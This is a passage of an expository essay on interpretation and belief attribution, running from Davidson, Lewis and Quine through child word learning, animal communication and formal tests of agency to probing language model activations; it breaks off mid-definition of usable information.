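Richard Grandy pointed out in 1973 that charity can lead us to credit people with knowledge they could not have. Suppose a guest at a party looks across the room at a man drinking water from a martini glass and says, "The man with the martini is a philosopher." The man is not a philosopher, but a man the guest has never seen is out in the garden with a martini, and he is one. Under a rule that simply maximised true statements, the guest would be talking about the man in the garden. Grandy preferred to ask what we would have thought in the guest's place. Lewis likewise requires the interpreter to attribute to Karl the errors we would have made with Karl's evidence and training.

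Charity also judges other people by the interpreter's own opinions. Lewis accepts this and suggests that opinions we do not hold would be no better a standard. He also allows that training may have taught Karl to like raw eel or to generalise too quickly. Interpretation then requires only that Karl and the interpreter learn from evidence in roughly similar ways and have roughly similar basic values. This assumption is much weaker than assuming agreement, but it would still be a poor guide to a creature whose basic values were entirely unlike ours.

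McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues against charity, the principle that interpretation must make people mostly right. If the principle were true, nobody could raise the worry that all our beliefs about the world might be false. But people can raise it, so he concludes that charity cannot be a condition for having beliefs. It does seem possible to interpret people who are badly wrong. If a tribe held that the stars were holes in a dome with fire behind it, we would still say their beliefs were about the stars, because the stars are what they point at and steer by.

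Davidson could reply that this tribe is right about a great deal, including where the stars are and when they rise. He accepted the consequence that McGinn calls absurd. If a computer had always fed signals to a brain in a vat, he would take the brain's word "tree" to refer to whatever regularly caused its use, which would be something in the computer. Many of the brain's remarks about trees would then be true. But this answers only part of the worry, because ruling out some errors leaves many others possible, as Lewis says of a similar argument by Putnam. The reply also doesn't help somebody whom scientists put in a vat last night, since that person learned the word from real trees.

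### Whether some things are easier to refer to

Charity cannot rule out the permuted interpretation, because that interpretation makes the same sentences true. Lewis therefore adds a condition on what words refer to. Most collections of things are miscellaneous, like his example of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few have members that really are alike, and he calls these more *eligible*, though other philosophers usually say more *natural*. The best interpretation balances making our beliefs true against giving our words natural referents.

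Naturalness comes in degrees. The most natural properties are the basic ones that physicists look for, such as mass and charge. The longer it takes to define another property from these, the less natural it is. Lewis ranks silver things above metal things, metal things above green ones, and green things above "grue" ones. "Grue", a word Nelson Goodman invented, applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. In a world with many animals, a permuted "cat" would usually apply to a far worse jumble than "grue" does.

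Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover which properties are basic, and that anyone who treats all groupings as equal has trouble explaining what physicists have discovered. His answer works well for charge but less well for cats, because nobody knows how long a definition of "cat" in terms of charge and mass would be.

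Williams turns this into an objection by considering an interpretation on which all our words refer to numbers. Logicians can construct one, with definitions of moderate length, for any consistent theory they can write down as a list of axioms. In a world whose physics was complicated enough, the definitions of everyday kinds might be longer than these, and the numerical interpretation would then rank higher than the ordinary one. One response is to count some large-scale kinds, such as cats, as natural in their own right. But the ranking then no longer comes from physics, and someone has to say which large-scale kinds qualify.

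Even if these problems can be solved, naturalness does not help with Quine's example. Lewis concedes in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, "if any". Naturalness gives a reason to reject the interpretation on which "Nana" refers to a cherry, but hardly any reason to prefer rabbits to rabbit stages.

### How children narrow the options

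Children face a version of the linguist's problem without a first language to translate into, and they still learn thousands of words. In 1988 the psychologists Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel studied how three- and four-year-olds decide whether a new word names a whole object or one of its parts. They showed a child a picture, used a new word for it, and asked whether the word meant "this whole thing" or "just this part".

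Young children seem to assume that a new word names a whole object, unless they already have a name for that object. Markman and Wachtel showed children pictures of objects and gave them a new word with each. When the children had no name for the object, such as a pagoda shown with the word "finial" (the ornament on its roof), they took the word to mean the part only 20% of the time. For familiar objects, such as a fire engine shown with the word "boom", they did so 57% of the time. In another experiment, all the children saw the same objects, but some were first taught a name for the whole object. Those children were more likely to take the next word as the name of a part.

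In 1991, Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke tested Quine's conjecture that children do not distinguish objects from stuff until they learn the grammar that marks the difference, such as "a cup" and "some water". Their subjects were two-year-olds, many of whom had not yet learned this grammar. They showed a child a solid object, such as a T-shaped copper pipe fitting, and said, "This is my blicket." They then offered a plastic T and several small pieces of copper, and asked for the blicket. In other trials they used a soft substance, such as a cream, arranged in a distinctive shape, and the child chose between another substance in the same shape and several small heaps of the same cream.

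The children matched solid objects by shape and number, ignoring material, and matched soft substances by material, ignoring shape and number. The results did not depend on how much grammar a child knew or on whether the experimenter's sentence gave a grammatical clue. When the experimenters left out the new word and just asked the children to choose, they chose differently, so with the word they were not just picking whatever looked most similar.

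These results count strongly against Quine's conjecture about development, although language may still affect doubtful cases. In 1997 Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner compared American children with Japanese children, whose language does not mark the distinction as English does. Both groups went by shape for complex objects. For simple solid lumps, such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax, American children still went by shape, but Japanese children showed no clear preference.

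Shared expectations like these explain why people agree. A parent who says "rabbit" and a child who hears it both expect a word for the whole animal, so the child soon uses it as the parent does. But the experiments do not show that "rabbit" refers to rabbits rather than rabbit stages. A child who took "blicket" to refer to stages of T-shaped things would also choose the plastic T. So would a child who took it to refer to *undetached* parts of T-shaped things, because the alternative was small pieces of copper that were no longer attached to anything. The psychologists described the children's choices in terms of whole objects because that description is the simplest and because they share the children's expectations.

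### Translating without parallel texts

Most translation programs learn from texts that people have already translated. Researchers have also asked whether a program could learn to translate from two separate collections of text, with no translations and no objects to point at. Shafi Goldwasser, David Gruber, Adam Kalai and Orr Paradise analyzed this question mathematically in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2023).

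Their starting point is that good translations usually make sense and bad ones often do not. In a simplified version of their argument, Θ is the set of candidate translators, |Θ| is the number of candidates, and one of them is right. Suppose that a translator gets a share ε of texts wrong, and that each wrong translation has a probability α of being obvious nonsense in English. Each text then has a probability αε of exposing the translator. After m texts, the expected number of translators at least this bad that still look acceptable is at most

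|Θ| × (1 − αε)^m ≤ |Θ| × e^(−αεm),

which falls to one when

m = ln|Θ| / (αε).

This resembles Shannon's unicity distance, with the number of possible translators replacing the number of keys and the risk of nonsense replacing the redundancy of English. For example, if translation required only matching 10,000 foreign words one to one with 10,000 English words, there would be 10,000! possible dictionaries and ln|Θ| would be about 82,000. With α = 0.5, ruling out every dictionary that gets more than 1% of texts wrong would take about 16 million texts. The formula assumes that someone has enough computing power to check every dictionary.

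Goldwasser and colleagues assume that correct translations will seem plausible to an English reader and that errors produce nonsense more or less at random. They do not assume that the two languages have similar grammar or cover the same subjects. They found that translation becomes easier when the language is more complex and when its users have more in common with us. Quine's rival manuals violate the assumption about errors, because their changes compensate for one another and every sentence still makes sense. Putnam's permutation leaves the translation unchanged, so a program that outputs "Nana is on the mat" has translated correctly whether the English word "Nana" refers to a cat or a cherry.

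*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Rishi Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that relies on a much stronger similarity. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two networks usually assign different numbers to the same sentence. Jha and colleagues trained a program to convert one network's embeddings into another's without showing it both networks' embeddings of the same text. They rewarded it when a second program could not distinguish converted embeddings from genuine ones, when converting an embedding there and back returned the original, and when embeddings that were close together stayed close after conversion.

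For the best pairs of networks, the similarity between converted and genuine embeddings reached 0.92, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. In some tests the program matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their partners without a mistake.

This works only if the two sets of embeddings have nearly the same shape and that shape is irregular. If the embeddings of four texts formed a square in each set, one square would fit onto the other in eight ways, and distances alone could not show which was right. An earlier method that Alexis Conneau and colleagues published in 2017 lined up the embeddings of single words in two languages. It worked well for English and Spanish, but in 2018 Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić found that it matched almost no words correctly between English and Finnish or English and Estonian. The networks in Jha and colleagues' study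 had all learned from human writing, so success with them is weak evidence that their method would work for a language whose speakers live very differently.

### Whales, elephants and monkeys

Sperm whales communicate with short series of clicks called codas. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas and found that the whales combine a limited set of rhythms and tempos with small changes in timing and an occasional extra click. Codas could therefore carry more information than biologists had thought, but the study doesn't show what any of them means. The formula for dictionaries suggests that even if the whales had only 150 signals, each equivalent to one English word, it would take about 12,000 texts to rule out every dictionary that was wrong about more than 10% of texts. Each text would also have to be long enough for a bad translation to look like nonsense, and a single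 coda is probably too short for that.

Other researchers record the circumstances of each call, as Quine's linguist did. Michael Pardo and colleagues (2024) trained a statistical model on 469 calls by wild African elephants. The model correctly identified the elephant being addressed in 27.5% of calls, compared with about 8% when they gave it meaningless data. They also played recordings to 17 elephants, which responded more strongly to calls originally addressed to them than to calls addressed to others. The elephants may use something like names, though the researchers could not isolate the part of a call that served as a name. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues described the context of 700 bonobo recordings using more than 300 features, such as what the caller was doing. They concluded that in some combinations of calls, one call changes the meaning of the other.

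These studies assume that animals' calls depend on circumstances that people also notice, and that people's lists of features include the ones that matter to the animals. Even when both assumptions are true, a call may have several possible readings. Vervet monkeys give one kind of alarm call for eagles, and those that hear it look up or run into the bushes. The call could mean "eagle", "danger from above" or "take cover", since all three fit what the monkeys do. To choose "eagle", an interpreter has to treat the call as expressing a belief about what is there, not just as a signal that makes other monkeys hide. Davidson and Lewis could assume that the people they wanted to interpret had beliefs.

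## When a thermostat can be said to have beliefs

Davidson and Lewis wanted to know what a person believes. With a simpler system, an interpreter must first decide whether it has beliefs at all. The usual example is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room is colder than the set temperature and off when the room is warm enough.

### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses the laws of physics and the system's materials. In an old thermostat, one metal in a two-metal strip shrinks more than the other as the strip cools, so the strip bends until it touches a contact and completes a circuit. From the *design stance*, the observer ignores the metals and assumes the device will do what its makers built it to do. This is quicker, but the prediction fails if the contact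 has corroded.

From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the thermostat as a rational agent that turns on the boiler because it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes the room is at 17, and believes the boiler will warm it.

How much this last stance helps depends on the system. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares three cases. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. A mechanical description of a network that plays the board game Go is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. The thermostat lies between them, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting".

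In a 1981 essay, Dennett claimed that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by taking the intentional stance, and that there is nothing more to having them. He considered the objection that everything would then have beliefs. For example, we could correctly predict that a lectern will not move by saying it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replied that we could already predict this without mentioning beliefs.

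Dennett also explained why a thermostat's beliefs would have so little content. If someone connected the same switch to a float, it would keep a water tank full, so hardly anything about the switch concerns temperature. If engineers let the thermostat detect people shivering and order its own fuel, fewer interpretations would fit. Dennett thought that enough such additions would leave only one interpretation in practice, though never in principle.

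### Whether successful prediction is enough

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that even thermostats have beliefs, such as the belief that the room is too cold. Searle answered that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. His answer will not persuade anyone who thinks that beliefs come in degrees and that a thermostat has them only to a tiny degree.

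Ned Block's 1981 example is harder to dismiss. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. An observer could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent person, but it does no thinking. Nobody could build the machine, because there are too many possible conversations. But if Block is right about this case, whether something has beliefs depends on how it produces its behaviour, not only on how well the intentional stance predicts that behaviour.

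Another objection is that usefulness depends on who is predicting. Martians who could calculate the path of every atom in a person would have no use for the intentional stance, yet people would still have beliefs. Dennett replied that such Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can place the same order by telephone, by letter or with a nod. The Martians could calculate each sequence of movements but would not see that any of them would have placed the same order. This reply makes belief depend on a pattern in behaviour rather than on what a particular predictor finds useful, but it doesn't answer Block's objection, because his machine shows the same pattern.

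The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that thermostats lack beliefs for a different reason. The strip's bending carries information about temperature, but the strip controls the boiler only because an engineer connected them. In an animal that learns, an internal state comes to control movement because of what that state has indicated in the animal's past. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, leave this dispute open and propose to study "as-if" agency. Even if thermostats lack something essential, a theory can explain in what sense they behave as if they were agents.

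### Matching physical changes to Bayes' rule

One way to make this exact is to require that the beliefs attributed to a system change as they should when it receives new information. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts with a *machine*, which has a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule γ(y′ | y, s) that gives the probability that input s takes the machine from state y to state y′.

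The interpreter adds two things. The first is a model, φ(s | h), of how probable each input is under each hypothesis h about the outside world. The second is an interpretation map, ψ(h | y), which says how much probability the machine gives to h when it is in state y. An interpretation is *consistent* if, whenever input s can take the machine from y to y′,

ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = ψ_S(s | y) × ψ(h | y′)

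for every hypothesis h. Here ψ_S(s | y) is the probability that the machine gives to receiving s next, which is the sum of ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) over all the hypotheses.

The condition is that the belief in h before the input, multiplied by the probability of that input if h is true, equals the belief in h afterwards multiplied by the overall probability of the input. Dividing both sides by that overall probability, ψ_S(s | y), gives Bayes' rule. The machine need not calculate anything, as long as it physically enters a state that the map pairs with the right updated belief. The condition must hold for every state and input, including those that never occur, much as Chalmers required for running a program.

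A similar equation allows the hidden facts to change over time, and we can apply it to a simple thermostat. The room is either cold or warm at each step. A cold reading puts the thermostat in the state "on" and a warm reading puts it in "off", whatever its previous state. If readings are always right in the interpreter's model, "on" can consistently be interpreted as certainty that the room is cold. If instead the model has readings that are right 90% of the time, and a room that is equally likely to be cold or warm at each step regardless of the past, "on" can consistently be interpreted as 90% confidence that the room is cold.

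A third interpretation fails. It assumes that readings are sometimes wrong and that a cold room tends to stay cold. Two cold readings in a row should then give more confidence that the room is cold than a single cold reading after a warm one, but both leave the thermostat in the same state. The equation therefore rules out interpreting the thermostat as gathering evidence in this way, but it does not settle what the beliefs are about. If the interpreter replaced "the room is cold" with "the stock market is down" throughout, every number would stay the same, as in Putnam's permutation.

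Some consistent interpretations are trivial. If the model contains only one hypothesis, any machine can be consistently interpreted as always being certain of it. For machines with finitely many states and inputs, Virgo and colleagues also show that if every input can lead from any state to any other, all the states must carry the same beliefs. From a given state, Bayes' rule allows only one updated belief after each input, and the machine may then be in any state, so every state must represent that belief. The beliefs of such a machine can therefore change only if some transitions are impossible under at least one input.

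The equation also sets no condition on inputs the machine gives zero probability. We could therefore interpret the thermostat in its "on" state as certain that the room will be cold forever. When a warm reading arrives, it switches to "off" and becomes equally certain of the opposite, and the interpretation still counts as consistent. Virgo and colleagues suggest several stricter definitions that might handle such cases, but leave them for later work.

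### A counter with two sets of beliefs

Consider a counter that starts at 0, adds one when a coin lands heads and subtracts one when it lands tails. Virgo and colleagues interpret this counter as comparing two hypotheses: that the coin lands heads with probability 0.75, and that it does so with probability 0.25. Suppose that the counter at 0 treats the two as equally likely. Heads is three times as probable on the first hypothesis as on the second, so each heads multiplies the odds by 3 and each tails divides them by 3. When the counter shows n, the odds are 3ⁿ to 1, and the belief in the first hypothesis is

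3ⁿ / (1 + 3ⁿ).

At n = 2 this is 9/10. (The formula printed in the paper gives two probabilities that add up to a half and favours the wrong hypothesis, but the model it describes leads to the values here.)

We can check the consistency equation for another heads. The left side is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The overall probability of heads is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, and the belief at n = 3 is 27/28, so the right side is 0.7 × 27/28 = 0.675.

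The same counter can compare a 0.9 probability of heads with a 0.1 probability. Each heads then multiplies the odds by 9, so the odds are 9ⁿ to 1 when the counter reads n.

| Counter shows | Belief in 0.75 against 0.25 | Belief in 0.9 against 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.9986 |

Both columns satisfy the equation at every step. Many other columns do too, because the interpreter may choose any starting odds and any pair of probabilities that add up to 1. If the first reading started at odds of 1 to 9, a count of 2 would mean even odds.

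Consistency does rule out some pairs of hypotheses. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is either 0.75 or 0.5. Heads multiplies the odds in favor of 0.75 by 1.5 and tails multiplies them by 0.5, so one of each should leave the odds at three-quarters of what they were. But one of each returns the counter to its starting number, and the map gives each number only one belief, so it can't represent the change in odds.

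The two columns also imply different expectations about the next toss. With the counter at 2, the first column gives heads a 70% chance and the second gives it 89%. Nothing the counter does would show which expectation to attribute to it. Virgo and colleagues conclude that nobody can find the correct interpretation by studying a machine's internal workings alone, though they leave open that its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history might determine it.

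### Adding goals

If the counter acted on its beliefs, its actions might show which beliefs it had. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the approach to machines with outputs. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the true state of the world. It specifies the hidden states, the available actions, how each action changes the hidden state, what the agent observes, and a numerical reward for taking each action in each state.

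An interpretation must now meet two conditions. The attributed beliefs must change by Bayes' rule, taking into account the effects of the machine's own actions, and the machine must always take the best action for those beliefs. In symbols,

ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)),

where ω(m) is the machine's output in state m, ψ(m) is the belief attributed to it in that state, and π* is the rule that maximises expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. The machine never observes the rewards. They belong to the interpretation, and so does the hidden world, which need not resemble the machine's real surroundings. An agent in this sense can be wrong about everything outside it, provided that its actions would be best if it were right.

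Suppose we connect the coin counter to a lamp that lights whenever the counter shows 2 or more. At each step, a lit lamp earns 1 point if the coin favours heads and loses c points if it favours tails, while a dark lamp earns nothing. The lamp has no effect on the coin, so the best rule is to light it whenever the odds that the coin favours heads are greater than c to 1. If the chance of heads is 0.75 under one hypothesis and 0.25 under the other, the odds are 3 at a count of 1 and 9 at a count of 2, so a penalty of 5 explains the behaviour exactly. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are 9 and 81, and a penalty of 50 explains it equally well. The lamp's behaviour is therefore consistent with a machine that is moderately confident and moderately cautious, or with one that is very confident and very cautious.

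The output does rule out the weaker beliefs combined with the larger penalty. With a penalty of 50, a machine with those beliefs would keep the lamp dark until the count reached 4. So if we knew the machine's goal, we could learn something about its beliefs, and vice versa, but we can't determine both from its behaviour alone.

A thermostat passes this test too. We can interpret it as knowing whether the room is cold, and as wanting the room to be warm if the fuel does not cost too much. Biehl and Virgo point out that, unlike Dennett, they check only whether an interpretation is consistent, not whether it improves anyone's predictions. Their conditions are also strict enough to exclude a machine that updates its beliefs almost correctly, or chooses an action slightly worse than the best one, so real animals would presumably fail. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these conditions to be precise,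 not because living things meet them.

### Interpreting outward behaviour alone

These interpretations use a machine's internal states, but the intentional stance traditionally does not, since an observer can take it towards something whose internal workings are unknown. McGregor, timorl and Virgo therefore describe a system only by its *policy*, which gives the probability of each output after every possible series of inputs and earlier outputs. An observer who knew the policy would know how the system would behave in any circumstances, but not how it worked.

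A *teleo-environment* combines beliefs and goals. It is an imagined world that receives the system's actions, sends back sensor readings, and at each step produces a signal of success or failure that the system cannot see. The goal is to make success happen at least once. If no other policy has a higher chance of success in that world than the system's own, an interpreter may say that the system believes it is in such a world and is trying to succeed there.

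The beliefs attributed to a system can depend on its goal. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once in two steps. It has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step and entering world X, and a 10% chance of failing and entering world Y, but it can't tell which has happened. Succeeding at the second step requires action A in X and action B in Y. The system should choose B, although X is nine times as likely, because in X it has already succeeded. It therefore acts as though it were sure of being in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating *value-laden filtering*, because the system's beliefs change as if it had learned that it had not yet succeeded.

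They also show that an interpreter can avoid this oddity by changing the imagined world so that success can occur only once. The system then updates in the ordinary Bayesian way, and its policy is still optimal. So how its beliefs change depends partly on the interpreter's choice.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical companion paper, proves that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never leaves an output to chance. For any deterministic policy, one can construct a teleo-environment that offers a chance of success at every step until the system departs from the policy, after which success is impossible. Only that policy is optimal there. Conversely, a policy that leaves something to chance is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, so are those policies, and it is therefore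 not the only optimal one.

By this standard, a stone is a perfectly rational agent that believes it will lose everything if it moves. McGregor and colleagues agree that such explanations of real systems would rarely be useful. But their theorem is a problem for the hope that an observer could recognise agents by some special way they behave. They admit that their theory cannot yet rank interpretations as better or worse, which Dennett's appeal to usefulness was supposed to do.

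The right way to interpret a system may depend on limits on what it can remember or calculate. One example adapts a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who must take the second of two identical-looking exits but cannot remember having passed the first. A driver who always exits leaves too early, and one who never exits misses both. The only optimal policy without memory is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which works a quarter of the time. Better policies require a memory that the driver lacks. An interpreter who takes such limits into account might be able to reject interpretations that demand too much or too little of the system, but nobody has yet turned this into a general rule.

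### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues try to preserve Dennett's idea that some systems deserve the intentional stance more than others. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A *device* reacts to inputs by a fixed rule, possibly with some randomness, while an *agent* usually takes the best action for some goal. If M_d and M_g are the average probabilities that the two classes give to the observed behaviour, and neither class is more likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

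p(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The test of this idea uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on the kind of square in front of it and on its last move, while an agent tries to reach one of the balloons.

The odds were hundreds of millions to one for a device when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and about 940 to 1 for an agent when it went straight to a balloon. An agent was also the better explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, since a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

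The result can depend entirely on which goals are on the list. In one test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned towards the green one before reaching it. The figures that Orseau and colleagues report favour an agent by roughly 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 if agents may change goals, but a device by about 10¹² to 1 if they may not. Similarly, a triangle that followed the walls counted as a device, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

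Allowing every computable device and every computable goal would remove this dependence on a short list, but it would bring back the additive constant that separates two programming languages. Here the constant is the length of a program that finds the best action for any goal, and an agent explanation can never be shorter than a device explanation by much more than this length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising explanations that take a long time to compute. They then have to penalise goals as well, because otherwise agents' planning would go unpenalised and nearly everything would look like an agent.

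### Whether the system would act differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is as good at stopping water as something trying to stop it, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

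In one example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so it goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left does so with probability 0.3. An experimenter can move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse then changes direction, its choice depended on where the choice would lead.

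Further experiments can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the experimenter makes finding cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice. That would show that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If its choices no longer affect anything, the mouse should also stop responding to the location of the cheese.

An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat *together with* the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, which fits Dretske's view that a thermostat's purpose comes from its engineer.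 They apply the same test to machine learning, where a trained program that no longer learns usually fails but the training process passes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a similar definition of what it calls "functional agency", based on what a system does and not on whether it has experiences.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. The experimenter must already have chosen the variables, such as the mouse's position. The experimenter must also be able to change the rule behind each variable in any way and let the agent learn of the change. Any agent must respond with the best possible policy. A stubborn or confused mouse might keep heading right despite the change, and the experimenter would fail to recognize it as an agent.

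### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a score, rather than a yes-or-no answer, for how strongly a system's behaviour is directed towards a given goal. The method considers policies that favour actions with higher expected reward but are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's choices than uniform guessing does.

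For the mouse, guessing gives each direction a probability of one half. If it always heads for the likelier side, a policy that strongly favours cheese predicts every choice, and the score is one bit per choice. If it does so 80% of the time, the score is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits.

If nothing it does affects its chance of getting cheese, the score for cheese is zero, since no direction is better than another.

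MacDermott and colleagues note that any such measure must avoid the trivial result that every policy maximises some goal made to fit it, so they let the observer restrict goals to variables that exclude the system's own actions. An observer who does this can't say that a stone's goal is to do whatever stones do. The worlds in McGregor and colleagues' proof rely on goals of this kind. The restriction helps less if the permitted variables record the actions anyway, as a triangle's position on a grid nearly does.

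The score also depends on the test conditions. A clockwork toy that always goes right would get the full bit as long as the cheese was usually on the right. If the cheese changed sides at random but stayed visible, the toy would score zero and an attentive mouse would still score one.

The table compares what an interpreter must supply before using each method, and how each treats the thermostat.

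| Method | What the interpreter must supply | The thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Virgo and colleagues | Internal states, inputs and transitions, and a model of the hidden facts | Has consistent beliefs, on many interpretations |
| Biehl and Virgo | The same, with outputs, possible actions and rewards | Has consistent beliefs and goals, on many interpretations |
| McGregor and colleagues | Outputs for every possible series of inputs | Is optimal for many combinations of beliefs and goals |
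| Orseau and colleagues | Inputs and outputs, an environment, classes of devices and goals, and priors | Is a borderline case |
| Kenton and colleagues | Variables, and ways to change the rules behind them | Is an agent only together with its design process |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A causal model that marks the decisions, and a goal or a set of variables for goals to concern | Scores highly for keeping the room near its setting, if the heater works normally |

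Every method also requires someone to decide whether the system is the metal strip, the strip with its boiler, or the whole house. Only the causal test helps much with this, by showing which variables respond to changes in the others. Kenton and colleagues raise the same difficulty for Flint's definition of an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of outcomes. A heated house fits that definition, but the definition does not determine which part of the house is the agent.

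The first three methods make it hard to claim that a system has beliefs just because someone can consistently attribute them to it, since someone can do that with almost anything. Dennett's stronger requirement is that the beliefs be useful for prediction. By that standard the thermostat has beliefs in a very weak sense at most, because a one-line rule about when it switches predicts its behaviour just as well. Someone who agrees with Block or Dretske will want to know how the system produces its behaviour and how it came to work that way, which even a complete record of its inputs and outputs would not show.

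## Whether a language model's internal states are beliefs

A critic of the thermostat who wants to know how a system produces its behaviour can learn a good deal about a language model. The model splits a text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers transforms these lists, and the model uses the last one to give every possible next token a probability. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The numbers in the lists are the model's *activations*. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of them, change a few, and run the model again from the same starting point.

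Access to a model's internal states is useful because its text is poor evidence of what it believes, if it believes anything. A model that learned to imitate people's writing may repeat their misconceptions. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that a model cannot receive the winnings and may not want them. They suggest looking inside the model for a state that functions as a belief. The internal states are unlabeled numbers, so the researcher has to supply an interpretation map.

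### Probes and control tasks

The usual map is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. They run true and false statements through the model, record the activations at the end of each statement, and adjust the probe until it gives numbers near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The probe never sees the text. The simplest kind computes

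p = σ(θ · φ + b),

where φ is the list of activations, θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations. If the probe works well, researchers may call this a "truth direction".

A successful probe may have found something the model already represents, or it may have learned to compute the answer itself. If the activations preserve which sentence went in, a flexible enough probe with enough training examples can learn any labelling, much as an unrestricted alignment map can fit any algorithm to a network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For comparison, they created a *control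 task* by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, which it keeps wherever it appears. The language model would not be expected to represent these random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
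|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the largest can memorise nearly anything, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Probes may do slightly better on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

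Other researchers have criticised the choice of control. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task therefore only memorises labels, so the task is a poor imitation of language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate probe with prompts to the language model and still got 74.48% on the random labels, which casts doubt on the assumption that only a probe could learn them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, which is related to the simplicity measures that Dennett's test relies on. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents them as a baseline for probes.

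A probe for truth might memorise its examples, or it might detect a feature of the activations that merely correlates with truth in those examples. A control task will not reveal the second problem.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

Mutual information takes no account of how hard the data are to decode, as with the encrypted footage. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, remedy this by putting the decoder into the definition. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer may use. Then

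H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any rule f in V achieves,

where f[x](y) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct answer y after seeing x. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for an observer who does not see X. The *usable information* that X gives about Y is

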